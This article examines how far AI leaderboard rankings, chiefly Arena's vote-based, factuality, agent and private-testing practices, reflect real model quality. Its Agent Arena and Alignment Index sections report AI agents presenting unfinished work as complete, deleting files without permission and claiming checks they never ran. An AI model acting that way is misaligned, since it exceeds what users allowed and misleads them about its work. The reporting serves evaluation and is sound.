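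A company that runs a chat app may not want style control, because its customers will also see the headings and the friendly tone. A reader who wants to know which model is more often right should be careful with both the raw and the style-controlled scores. Style control estimates how people would vote if the answers looked alike, but people can still vote for a false answer that looks exactly like a true one.

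### Adding fact-checks to the votes

In July 2026 Arena began to measure errors directly. Its factuality ranking, which covers the text and search boards, combines people's votes with automated checks of the models' claims. Arena takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into claims, and keeps those it can verify on the web. It would keep "The current US president is 82 years old" but not "the president is doing a good job." AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims it has already verified.

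The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle is a tie when those claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false. If neither answer makes checkable claims, only the vote is used.

Arena then looks for the set of strengths that best fits both kinds of result. It minimises, apart from a small technical term,

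(1 − w) × misfit with the votes + w × misfit with the fact-checks

where w is the weight on factuality, set at 25%. With only two models, this amounts to a weighted average. If A gets 55% of the votes but only 35% of the factuality results, its combined share is 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 35, or 50%. A's 35-point lead in the votes disappears.

Arena has checked more than two million claims, including 1.3 million from about 130,000 battles on the text board. About 87% of the text claims were true. As factuality is given more weight in the scores, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain points or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lose points or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. Nearly every company's vote-based scores have been rising, but only OpenAI's flagship models have improved steadily in factuality from one release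 to the next.

Arena averages its fact checks over an answer's claims, so an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores lower than an answer with a single true claim, and a wrong drug dose counts no more than a wrong date. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason not to rank by factuality alone, since a model could get a perfect record by making no claims. The votes are supposed to prevent that, because people dislike empty answers.

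### What the fact-checks concede

In June 2025 LMArena called its votes high-quality because they come from people with a genuine interest in their own questions. A year later, Arena explained the new ranking by saying that people find factuality hard to evaluate and increasingly ask models about subjects they don't know, and that models are getting better than people at checking facts. This is a substantial concession, because interest in a question doesn't enable someone to recognise the right answer, and people often lack the knowledge to judge the answers they most need.

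Arena also found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote-based scores and their factuality scores. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy affects votes more than anything else they measured, but the two studies measure different things. The AI grader in Fradkin and colleagues' study scores a whole answer and can mark it down for failing to solve the problem, whereas Arena's checks treat a refusal as free of errors. Differences between models' average grades also make up only 9% of the variation in accuracy in Fradkin and colleagues' data. Voters can therefore react to terrible answers even if the final ranking is a weak guide to which of the leading models makes fewer false claims.

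Arena's standard ranking still doesn't include the factuality checks, and readers have to switch on the ranking that does. Arena chose the 25% weight to keep very inaccurate models from the top without ignoring what people like. Votes can't show whether that weight is right, because the checks are meant to correct the votes. A lawyer might want much more weight on factuality, especially since legal and government questions had the lowest share of correct claims. Arena has published charts showing how the scores change at other weights, but readers can't yet set their own.

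The hospital from the earlier example should look at the factuality ranking before choosing which models to try. It would learn something about how reliably the models answer patients' general questions, but little about how accurate their discharge letters would be. This is because Arena checks only what it can find on the web, and facts such as a patient's penicillin allergy are in the hospital's records.

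## Does the ranking agree with other measures of model quality?

Arena's fact-checks are one outside measure of the models it ranks, and they agreed only weakly with the votes. Comparing a leaderboard's scores with other measures can provide convergent and discriminant evidence, which means the scores agree more with measures of the same quality than with measures of different qualities. Such comparisons can also test predictive validity, which is how well the scores predict a later outcome that people care about.

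Which measures a ranking should agree with depends on what it is claimed to measure. A ranking for everyday chat doesn't have to predict which model is best at designing chips. But LMArena's gold-standard claim was about real-world performance, and people now give AI models work that is much longer and harder than chat.

### Chat votes and harder work

On 22 November 2026, four models were in the top ten on each of Arena's text board, web-development board and index of coding work by agents. The table combines the first two rankings, as IT之家 listed them, with Arena's *Coding Index* (2026). Labels in brackets show the level of reasoning effort.

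| Model | Text | Web development | Agent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st, 1527 (High) | 4th, 1769 (High) | 7th, 1291 (High) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd, 1513 (High) | 6th, 1765 (High) | 4th, 1327 (xHigh) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th, 1506 (High) | 2nd, 1819 (Max) | 2nd, 1380 (Max) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th, 1503 (Max) | 1st, 1824 (xHigh) | 1st, 1487 (Max) |

The four models rank in the opposite order on agent coding from their order on the text board. Differences in effort level partly explain this. At High effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scores only 1315 on the coding index, still above Gemini 4 Carbon's 1291 at the same level.

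Gaps between models can be compared across two vote-based boards because each gap corresponds to a win rate, though the scores themselves can't be compared. The first model would beat the tenth in about 54% of battles on the text board and about 61% on the web-development board, where the gap is 81 points. The difference between the boards was larger in early September, when IT之家 reported gaps of 15 and 172 points, or win rates of 52% and 73%. Both boards use human votes, so votes can separate the leading models when the task is hard enough. Everyday prompts are probably too easy to show much difference between those models.

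Mowshowitz (2026) similarly wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 is no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but is the one to use for long, complex or difficult tasks. The text board is consistent with the claim about everyday use, since the two models are three points apart and their intervals overlap. It does not show an advantage for Fable 5.2 on harder tasks.

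Capability tests show the model's strength more clearly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, it came first of 74 models on the company's Intelligence Index, scoring 65 against a median of 40. It took about 44 minutes per task. Someone who wants a travel plan will rarely benefit from the ability these tests measure, so seventh place for chat may be fair.

The rankings disagree most about OpenAI. On 22 November no OpenAI model was in the text board's top ten, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the board since September. Yet OpenAI had four of the top ten models for web development and three of the top ten for agent coding. Its GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on GDPx, a test of 206 professional tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They chose its eleven fields, including finance, law and biology, because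 they expect the best models to have the most impact there. OpenAI's models also do relatively well when Arena adjusts its scores for factuality.

Voters may dislike how OpenAI's models write, which is a good reason to rank them lower for chat. But a buyer using the text board to find the strongest model for technical work could easily overlook them.

The other measures don't fully agree with one another either. Kan and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, but it was fifth on Arena's web-development board and sixth on its coding index. They also call Gemini 4 Neon overrated, but it came fourth on the coding index. None of these tests is an obvious replacement for the votes as a gold standard.

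### Why a high correlation can mislead

IT之家's November tables give text and web-development scores for seven models, the four in the table above and three weaker Chinese ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71 across all seven, but this comes entirely from the gap between the stronger group and the weaker one. Among the four strongest models the correlation is −0.81, and the three Chinese models come in opposite orders on the two boards.

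Seven models are too few to establish how the two boards relate in general, and these seven aren't a random sample. But the pattern is common. Correlations, like reliability, tend to be lower within a group whose members are similar, which statisticians call range restriction. For example, height matters much less for who is the best professional basketball player than for who becomes a professional, because nearly all professionals are tall.

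The problem is severe for leaderboards because they include models of very different quality. Studies often report Spearman's rank correlation, which is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose two rankings of 55 models agree perfectly except that one has the top ten in reverse. The differences within the top ten are 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and their squares add up to 330. The correlation is then 1 − 1,980/166,320, or 0.988. Anyone who used the second ranking to choose among the ten best models would get every comparison wrong.

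A high correlation across a whole leaderboard is decent evidence that a test can tell strong models from weak ones. To support a choice between two leading models, a study has to report how well the test orders models that are close together.

### Judges checked against the votes

Developers use Arena most literally as a gold standard when they check automatic judges against it. The judge, an AI model, compares pairs of answers, a formula turns its verdicts into a ranking, and the developers report how well that ranking matches Arena's. In Arena-Hard, a well-known benchmark of this kind, the judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

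Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges on Arena battles between 55 models. Each judge graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the answer with the higher average won. The judges also graded each pair in the opposite order to cancel any preference for the first answer.

The judges' rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. But on individual battles, the judges matched the human verdict of A, B or tie only 44% to 49% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. When both the judge and the person picked a winner, they agreed in 72% to 78% of battles. Thousands of mediocre verdicts can still produce a good ranking, because many of the judges' errors cancel out and most of the 55 models are far apart.

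None of the eight correlations is as high as the 0.988 from the reversed-top-ten example. The judges did worse on the distances between models. Their scores differed from the vote-based scores by 28 to 63 points on average, more than the gap between first and tenth place on the text board. The judge with the highest correlation had the second-largest error.

Kargi and Salinas found that the judges exaggerated the gaps between models because the formula counted a narrow win the same as a decisive one. They corrected much of this exaggeration by converting the difference in grades into a win probability, so a win by 9 to 8 counted for less than a win by 8 to 2. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points, which is accurate enough to place a new model roughly but not to rank it within the top ten.

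The choice of judge can also change the result greatly. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5's win rate against the baseline was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The stated margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points because they covered sampling error but not the choice of judge.

### AutoEval and the limits of agreement

Arena's AutoEval scores a new model in less than an hour, using a judge model trained on millions of Arena votes. The new model answers prompts from real battles, and the judge estimates how likely people are to prefer each answer to an existing one. Arena then combines these estimates, as artificial votes, with human votes on the other models.

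Arena tested AutoEval sensibly, by training a judge on votes up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score models released later. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the eventual scores from human votes was above 0.98. Arena also reported accuracy by the size of the gap between two models' scores, which is much more useful. AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as indistinguishable even with human votes.

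AutoEval is a good way to shortlist models, which is what Arena suggests, but its published accuracy covers only pairs more than 10 points apart. Among the top ten text models of 22 November, only 15 of the 45 pairs are that far apart, and 17 are within 5 points.

All of this measures how well AutoEval predicts votes, not whether it can recognise better answers. Agreement with voters can mislead, just as a blood test's agreement with an imperfect biopsy can. Suppose one answer in each of 100 battles is right. Voters usually recognise it, but sometimes choose the wrong answer because it is longer. One judge always picks the right answer, and another always picks the longer one.

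| | Right answer is longer | Right answer is shorter | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of battles | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Voters choose the right answer | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| The accurate judge agrees with voters | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| The length judge agrees with voters | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| The length judge chooses the right answer | 70 | 0 | 70 |

When both judges are checked against the votes, the one that only measures length seems more accurate than the one that makes no mistakes. A developer who adjusted the accurate judge to match the votes better would make it less accurate.

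Arena says its judge predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models do. Some of that advantage may come from identifying good answers and some from predicting when voters will favour worse ones, but the figure doesn't measure how much comes from each.

Human votes can still help reveal biases that voters don't share. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. People have no reason to favor a judge's own writing, so their votes are a useful reference for finding this bias. Votes are a poor reference for finding a bias towards longer answers, because people have that bias too.

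### When voters and judges want different things

Specialist arenas apply the same method to narrower kinds of work. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for data analysis and mentions another, SciArena, for scientific questions that require reading the literature. On DSArena, users upload a dataset and a task, and two models each produce a complete report with figures, tables and conclusions. Users compare the reports without knowing which model wrote which.

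On DSArena, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models over four months. Claude Opus 5 came first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On Arena's text board in early September, Claude Opus 5 was only ninth, behind two older Opus models, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. This is more evidence that a chat ranking doesn't carry over to technical work. But the DSArena models averaged about 340 comparisons each, for a margin of error of roughly 37 points, so their exact order is uncertain.

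Voters most often said they chose a report because it was more complete. Reports with more figures and tables were more likely to win, even after Sun and colleagues accounted for which models had written them. Reports that took longer to produce were also more likely to win. The extra figures may have made the analysis clearer or only made it look thorough.

Sun and colleagues then gave 500 of the pairs to three AI judges. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges more often chose reports whose authors had used more tools and created more files. In their explanations, the judges emphasised whether the numbers were consistent and the statistics supported the conclusions.

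If the votes are the gold standard, the judges underrate figures and care too much about checking the numbers. That is hard to accept for data analysis, where a wrong number can make a beautiful report worthless. But the judges' explanations don't prove that they found errors, and tool calls are no better a sign of quality than figures. To settle the disagreement between voters and judges, statisticians would have to redo some of the analyses and count the mistakes in each report.

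### Agent Arena

Agent Arena, Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, dates from June 2026. Each user gives one agent a task and reacts to what it does. The agents use tools such as web search and a command line. Arena counted 160,480 of these tasks in one week. Writing code was the most common, at 17.5%, followed by research at 10.8%.

The first version combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
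- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it;
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command;
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

By 18 November, the main ranking no longer counted the invented tools, and it gave the other four signals equal weight.

An agent has several components, including the main model that chooses which tools to use, any helper models and the software that connects them. Arena draws the components at random for each session so it can estimate the effect of each one separately, though so far it has ranked only the main models. If users chose the models themselves, they would probably give the hardest jobs to the strongest ones, which would make those models look worse than they are. Random selection gives every model a similar mix of jobs and users, just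 as random assignment in a drug trial gives each treatment a similar mix of patients.

A model's effect on a signal is its average result minus the average across all models. Suppose three models complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks. The average is 50%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model completes 70%, the average rises to 55%, and the effects of the first three fall to +5, −5 and −15. Like Arena scores, these effects describe a model relative to its competitors, so they can change even when the model hasn't.

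There is a small exception to the random selection. Arena's help pages explain that the system may switch to another model if an agent's next response is likely to fail and break the session. If such sessions count towards the first model, its results include another model's responses in place of some of its own failures. If Arena drops them, the results leave out some of the first model's worst sessions.

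### How the agent ranking differs from the text ranking

In the week to 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Agent Arena with a net improvement of 27.4% (±3.0 points) over the average model. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 19.1% and Gemini 4 Neon with 18.3%. On the text board, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh, statistically tied with Claude Opus 5.5.

An older model shows a similar mismatch. In the agent ranking of 13 August, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a net improvement of 9.8%. At the end of November, IT之家 listed it 30th on the text board with 1482 points, about 20 fewer than its predecessors Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. IT之家 noted that Anthropic had promoted the model mainly for agentic coding and multi-step reasoning. Thirtieth out of more than 400 models is still high, so both rankings indicate that Claude Opus 4.8 is good, but they differ on how it compares with its close competitors, which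 is what a buyer usually needs to know.

These differences are evidence against using the text score to predict how well a leading model will do real work. They don't show that voters were wrong about chat, because a model can write a less pleasant answer and still be better at repairing a program over two hours.

The agent ranking, however, depends on which signals are counted. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the coding index by 107 points. But on users' verdicts about whether the task was complete, Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes first with 1346, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 1338 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1334. The large lead therefore comes from the other signals, such as praise and reliable use of the command line. Someone who cares mainly about finished tasks could reasonably treat the three models as equal. The median cost per coding task was $33.11 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $8.38 for Claude Sonnet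 5.5.

### Two signals redefined

In autumn 2026 Arena changed how it calculated two of the signals and explained why in its changelog. The first was steerability, which had measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. This gave models that made many mistakes more chances to do well, while a model that made none got no credit.

Suppose two models each do 100 tasks. Model A makes a mistake in 10 and fixes 5 when the user complains. Model B makes a mistake in 40 and fixes 28. The old score would be 50% for A and 70% for B, even though A leaves 5 tasks with an unfixed mistake and B leaves 12. Since 30 September, Arena has judged every response it can, so getting things right the first time counts, and repeated corrections lower the score more than a single one.

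Random selection couldn't prevent this problem. It makes all of A's sessions comparable with all of B's, but the old signal used only the moments after a mistake, and the models affect when those occur. A model that makes few mistakes may make them only on the hardest tasks, where they are also the hardest to fix.

The second change, on 12 October, had a similar cause. Arena had measured how many steps a model needed to recover from a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. Its rules for spotting failures also counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed errors that other commands had hidden. Arena now has an AI judge decide whether a command failed through the agent's fault, and divides the number of such failures by the number of commands.

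The second change moved many models in the ranking for that signal, although the models themselves had not changed. Both new definitions are clearly better than the old ones, and Arena deserves credit for explaining them and promising to publish recalculated scores. But for about four months, buyers who used the agent ranking relied partly on signals that could lower a model's score for being careful.

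### Is behaviour a better criterion?

User behaviour has advantages over votes as a measure of model quality. A user who asked for a working program can run it before calling the task complete, while someone voting on two chat answers may only skim them. Agent sessions can also last many turns, which gives faults more time to appear. Because people react to one agent at a time, a longer or prettier answer alongside it can't distract them.

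However, three of the four signals still come from users' reactions. A user who asks for a market report and doesn't notice an invented figure will praise the report and mark the task as complete, so for this kind of work the signals share the main weakness of votes. Arena found in its own analysis of the sessions that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing, and a bluff that the user didn't notice would count as a success.

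The fourth signal, reliable use of the command line, doesn't depend on what the user notices. But it is a less direct measure of what the user wants, since an agent can write a useless program without a single failed command.

Behaviour is still a proxy, but it is a better one than votes for tasks whose results users can test. Random selection is worth copying even for tasks that Arena's signals don't suit. The hospital choosing an assistant for discharge letters could randomly assign each letter to one of its two candidate models and have doctors record every correction they make. The corrections would measure the errors the hospital cares about, because doctors can recognise them.

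### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena launched an index of the failures that users are most likely to miss. It tracks three of them in agent sessions:

- an unauthorised action, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed;
- a false attribution, in which it credits the user with something the evidence contradicts;
- a deceptive completion, in which it claims to have finished a task when it hasn't.

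The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't done.

The text ranking gives little guidance about these failures. In November, the text board's top ten included Claude Opus 5.5 but not Grok 4.7, which had been on the board since September. Most chat prompts don't involve files that a model could delete or long tasks that it could abandon, so voters have almost no chance to see such behaviour.

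The index fills part of that gap, but serious failures may be too rare for it to separate the best models. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A failure in 1% of them would appear about 33 times, with a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. A model with a true rate of 1.0% could easily look worse than one with a rate of 1.2%. The sessions also show how agents behave in ordinary use, so an agent that rarely has a reason to cheat there could score well and still cheat when a task makes it tempting.

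The index also makes the other agent signals easier to interpret. A model that hides unfinished work can gain on task completion but should lose on deceptive completion, so buyers should check a high score on the first against the second. The reliability of both scores depends on how often Arena classifies sessions correctly. Outside reviewers with full access to the files could test this on a random sample of sessions, including those in which the user was satisfied and Arena found nothing wrong.

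## How much does private testing of many versions raise a score?

In all the comparisons so far, we took Arena's published scores at face value. But a lab may have tested many unreleased versions of a model (private variants) on the platform and published only the best one's score (selective disclosure).

"The Leaderboard Illusion" (Singh et al., 2025) drew public attention to private testing. It combined several sources covering about two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Both sides of the dispute that followed have a commercial interest. Arena sells evaluations to labs, and most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the labs they believe Arena favored.

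### Counting the hidden versions

Arena leaves private variants out of the data it releases. To find them, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. If a model consistently named one company, they attributed it to that company. They counted 27 variants from Meta before the launch of Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta then made one model public, and it entered the leaderboard in second place.

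The counts are rough, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong and a small sample of battles can miss some variants. Meta's total of 27 also looks high partly because the three months ended just before Meta's launch. But that total covers only the main leaderboard and leaves out 16 more Meta variants found on the image leaderboard.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It didn't dispute the 27 variants, but it denied favoring anyone. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the platform had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four for Cohere, all part of their own experiments, but LMArena's figure includes image models and covers a longer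 period.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were public. LMArena points out that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, but it also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. A small lab could have learned from the old policy that private testing existed without realising that it could test dozens of versions at once. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs.

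### Two simulated gains that don't fit together

To estimate how much private testing helps, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. In the May 2025 version of their study, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and elsewhere a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These can't both be right, since the best of 20 should score higher on average than the best of ten. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, or in the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues prepared for the conference.

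Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much the researchers let the scores vary. Arena ran its own simulation, based on real battles, in which all the variants were identical. The best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

The simulations give such different results because the winning model in Arena's simulation can only be lucky, while the winner in the simulation by Singh and colleagues can also be a better model.

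### How much of the winner's lead is luck?

Suppose a lab tests N variants whose true Arena scores have a standard deviation of t points around their average. Each measured score also has a random error with a standard deviation of s points, which depends on the votes that happened to come in. If the errors are independent of the true scores, and both follow a bell curve, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). The best one is then expected to lead the average by

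expected lead = m × √(t² + s²)

where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The first few variants therefore help the most, and going from 27 to 50 adds only about an eighth to the lead.

A variant may come first because it is good, because it was lucky, or both. On average, luck's share of the lead equals its share of the total variance:

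share due to luck = s² / (t² + s²)

The rest is a real difference in how much Arena's voters like the variants. With 3,000 votes per variant and evenly matched opponents, s is about 6.3 points. The table covers variants that are identical (t = 0) and variants that differ somewhat (t = 10 or 20).

| True spread t | Variants tested | Expected lead | Part due to luck | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
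| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 27 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 27 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 | 10 | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| 20 | 27 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

Luck has less effect on which variant wins when the variants differ more in quality, because a variant that is clearly better than the others will probably come first without it.

The formula supports Arena's estimate of 11 points. For 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each, it gives a gain of 14 points, or about 12 if a quarter of the votes are ties, because ties make the results less random.

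Arena's claim that the effect is negligible is harder to accept. If the lab behind the hospital's model A had picked the best of 27 identical copies, and the lab behind B had tested only one, luck would account for 13 of A's 15 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* also assumes at least 3,000 battles per variant. But LMArena has said it used to list models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, and Arena's minimum is now 1,000. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 50 identical copies would gain about 25 points.

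We can also use the formula to check the other side's figures. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a combined spread, √(t² + s²), of 65 points. Two versions of the same model would then typically differ by over 70 points, which seems far too much for candidates nearly ready for release. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of only 27 points, which is more believable.

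### Two tests on the real leaderboard

Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, an image-reading model, without telling Arena they were the same. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The figures in brackets are the margins of error on either side of each score.

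| Models | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Two different versions | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is statistical noise. LMArena is right about the noise, because the margin of error on the difference is about 30 points, and two identical copies with this few votes would typically score 12 points apart.

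But this doesn't address the complaint that a lab can benefit from noise by choosing which score to publish. Publishing the better score of two such copies would gain a lab about 6 points on average. In this case, it would also have moved the same model past four competitors.

The different versions were 38 points apart, slightly more than the margin of error of about 34 on that gap, so Arena's voters probably preferred one of them. The gap suggests a combined spread of roughly 30 points, close to the 27 needed to produce the smaller of the two simulated gains. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of models on a board with few votes. But if it is typical, a lab that tests many variants gains much more from real differences between them than from luck.

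### When is picking the best variant fair?

LMArena defends private testing by arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. If one of a lab's candidates really is better, the lab should release that one, and its customers benefit.

Singh and colleagues respond with a simulation of two companies. The company whose models are weaker on average scores higher because only it can test many variants. Suppose the first company's variants average 1480 points, with a true spread of 20, and it tests 27 of them with 3,000 votes each. The second company's variants average 1500, but it submits only one. The first company's top-scoring variant is expected to score 1522 and to have a true rating of 1518.

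Arena's voters would therefore be right to prefer the first company's published model. The ranking would mislead someone who wanted to know which company builds better models in general, but the average quality of 27 unreleased variants doesn't matter to a buyer, who can only buy the published model. The ranking is unfair because the second company didn't have the same access to private testing, which could have let it publish a model that scored about 1542.

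So it matters whether every lab knows about private testing and can afford it. Training many serious candidates costs money, so equal rules would still favor large labs, as they do in most product testing. Score gains from luck are harder to defend, because they don't give anyone a better model.

### Winners are lucky on other leaderboards too

Even if nobody tested privately, the top model's score on any leaderboard would probably still be partly luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value the most.

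Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the leader's score was inflated on 14 benchmarks with automatic or AI scoring. They drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again on each set, and recorded how far the winner's score on that set exceeded that model's score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the size of the full benchmark and subtracted it from the leader's score. The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

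On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction. Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing the winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

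Arena could apply a similar correction for competition among the models on its public board by resampling its votes. But this wouldn't correct for a lab's earlier choice of which variant to publish, because the withheld variants' scores wouldn't be in the data.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many variants a lab could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing, rather than guessing how many it did test. One leading model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on fixed tests, was ahead of its rival by 2.6 standard errors. Under their main assumptions, that lead is still good evidence if the lab tested up to 17 variants whose scores have a correlation of at least 0.56, but not if it tested 27.

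The correlation matters because similar models tend to fail the same questions, so they are lucky or unlucky together. In the cases Yang and Chen consider, the lead required after testing 27 similar variants is the same as after testing only 5 to 19 independent ones. Correlation should lower the required lead much less on Arena, where each variant answers different prompts from different voters.

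Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even with no allowance for hidden variants, the higher-ranked model's lead was statistically convincing in only three pairs. Private testing therefore adds little reason to doubt the other leads, which were already too small to trust.

### What fresh votes remove

Votes cast after a model's release had no influence on which variant the lab chose, so they aren't inflated by the luck that helped that variant get chosen. *Feedback on Figure 7* uses this to argue that continual testing makes this selection bias disappear.

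How fast the advantage from luck disappears depends on whether Arena keeps counting the old votes. If it does, the advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. The best of 27 identical copies starts with a 13-point advantage after 3,000 votes. After another 2,000 votes, about 8 points would remain, and after another 27,000, about 1. If Arena counted only the new votes, the expected advantage would be zero from the start, though the score would be imprecise for a while.

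The part of the lead that reflects voters' real preference would remain however many new votes were cast. In the table's last row, that part is 38 of the 42 points. LMArena takes this as a sign of "substantial model improvements", but voters can have a real preference for something that matters little outside Arena.

If half of the variance in the variants' true scores comes from accuracy and clarity, which users value everywhere, and half from habits that only Arena's visitors reward, then on average each source would contribute 19 of the 38 points. Votes from new visitors with the same tastes would still confirm all 38. The Decoder reported that Meta's chat-optimised version of Llama 4 did much better on Arena than the ordinary version Meta submitted later. This suggests that such habits can make a large difference.

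To learn how much of its top-scoring variant's lead will carry over to its own product, a lab needs to compare the variants outside the leaderboard. It could give two finalists to random groups of its customers and see which one they prefer or get more work done with.

### Which recommendations Arena adopted

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. In its rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, Arena adopts some of them in part but rejects the two that would restrict private testing most.

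| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the withdrawal of scores and publish every variant's result | Labs receive results privately and can withdraw a variant during testing | Refused |
| Set a public limit on variants per developer | Every developer may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" | Refused, though the rules now state that everyone may do it |
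| Set clear rules for retiring models | Arena keeps a public list of retired models, but gives only examples of reasons for retiring one | Partly adopted |
| Show models in battles according to how uncertain their scores are | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new or leading ones | Partly adopted |
| Publish all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | Arena publishes retirements and its ranking code, but doesn't promise a list of private variants | Partly adopted |

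A developer can withdraw a model from testing only before its release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. This prevents one kind of selective disclosure, but a lab has little need to hide a public model's score if it can test its candidates beforehand.

Arena also tries to make sure that a published score belongs to the model people can use. A lab that offers a model on Arena before its general release must publicly promise to release it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

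Arena's rules still allow up to 80% of battles to involve an unreleased model. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Arena also shares conversations from private testing with the labs, so labs that test more variants get more data to learn from.

### What the preliminary label tells readers

Arena mainly addresses the problem of luck by marking a score as preliminary if the lab tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes have arrived. This rule is stricter than LMArena's first plan in 2025, which would have applied the label only when a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel. Testing ten identical copies produces three-quarters of the gain from testing 27, so a threshold of ten would have missed much of the problem.

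The rule has become vaguer about fresh votes. The 2025 plan required 2,000, whereas Arena now promises only "enough" and doesn't state in its rules whether it keeps counting the old votes afterwards. Arena also uses the same label for a model that was a lab's only candidate and for one that beat 26 others, so readers who see it know that the score may fall, but not by how much.

Publishing the number of variants next to each score would let readers use a formula like the one above to estimate how much of the score is due to luck. It wouldn't reveal any lab's unreleased products, and protecting those is probably the strongest reason for keeping the individual scores private. A separate score based only on votes cast after release would help even more, because it would remove the luck and nobody would have to estimate it.

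### Would publishing every variant be enough?

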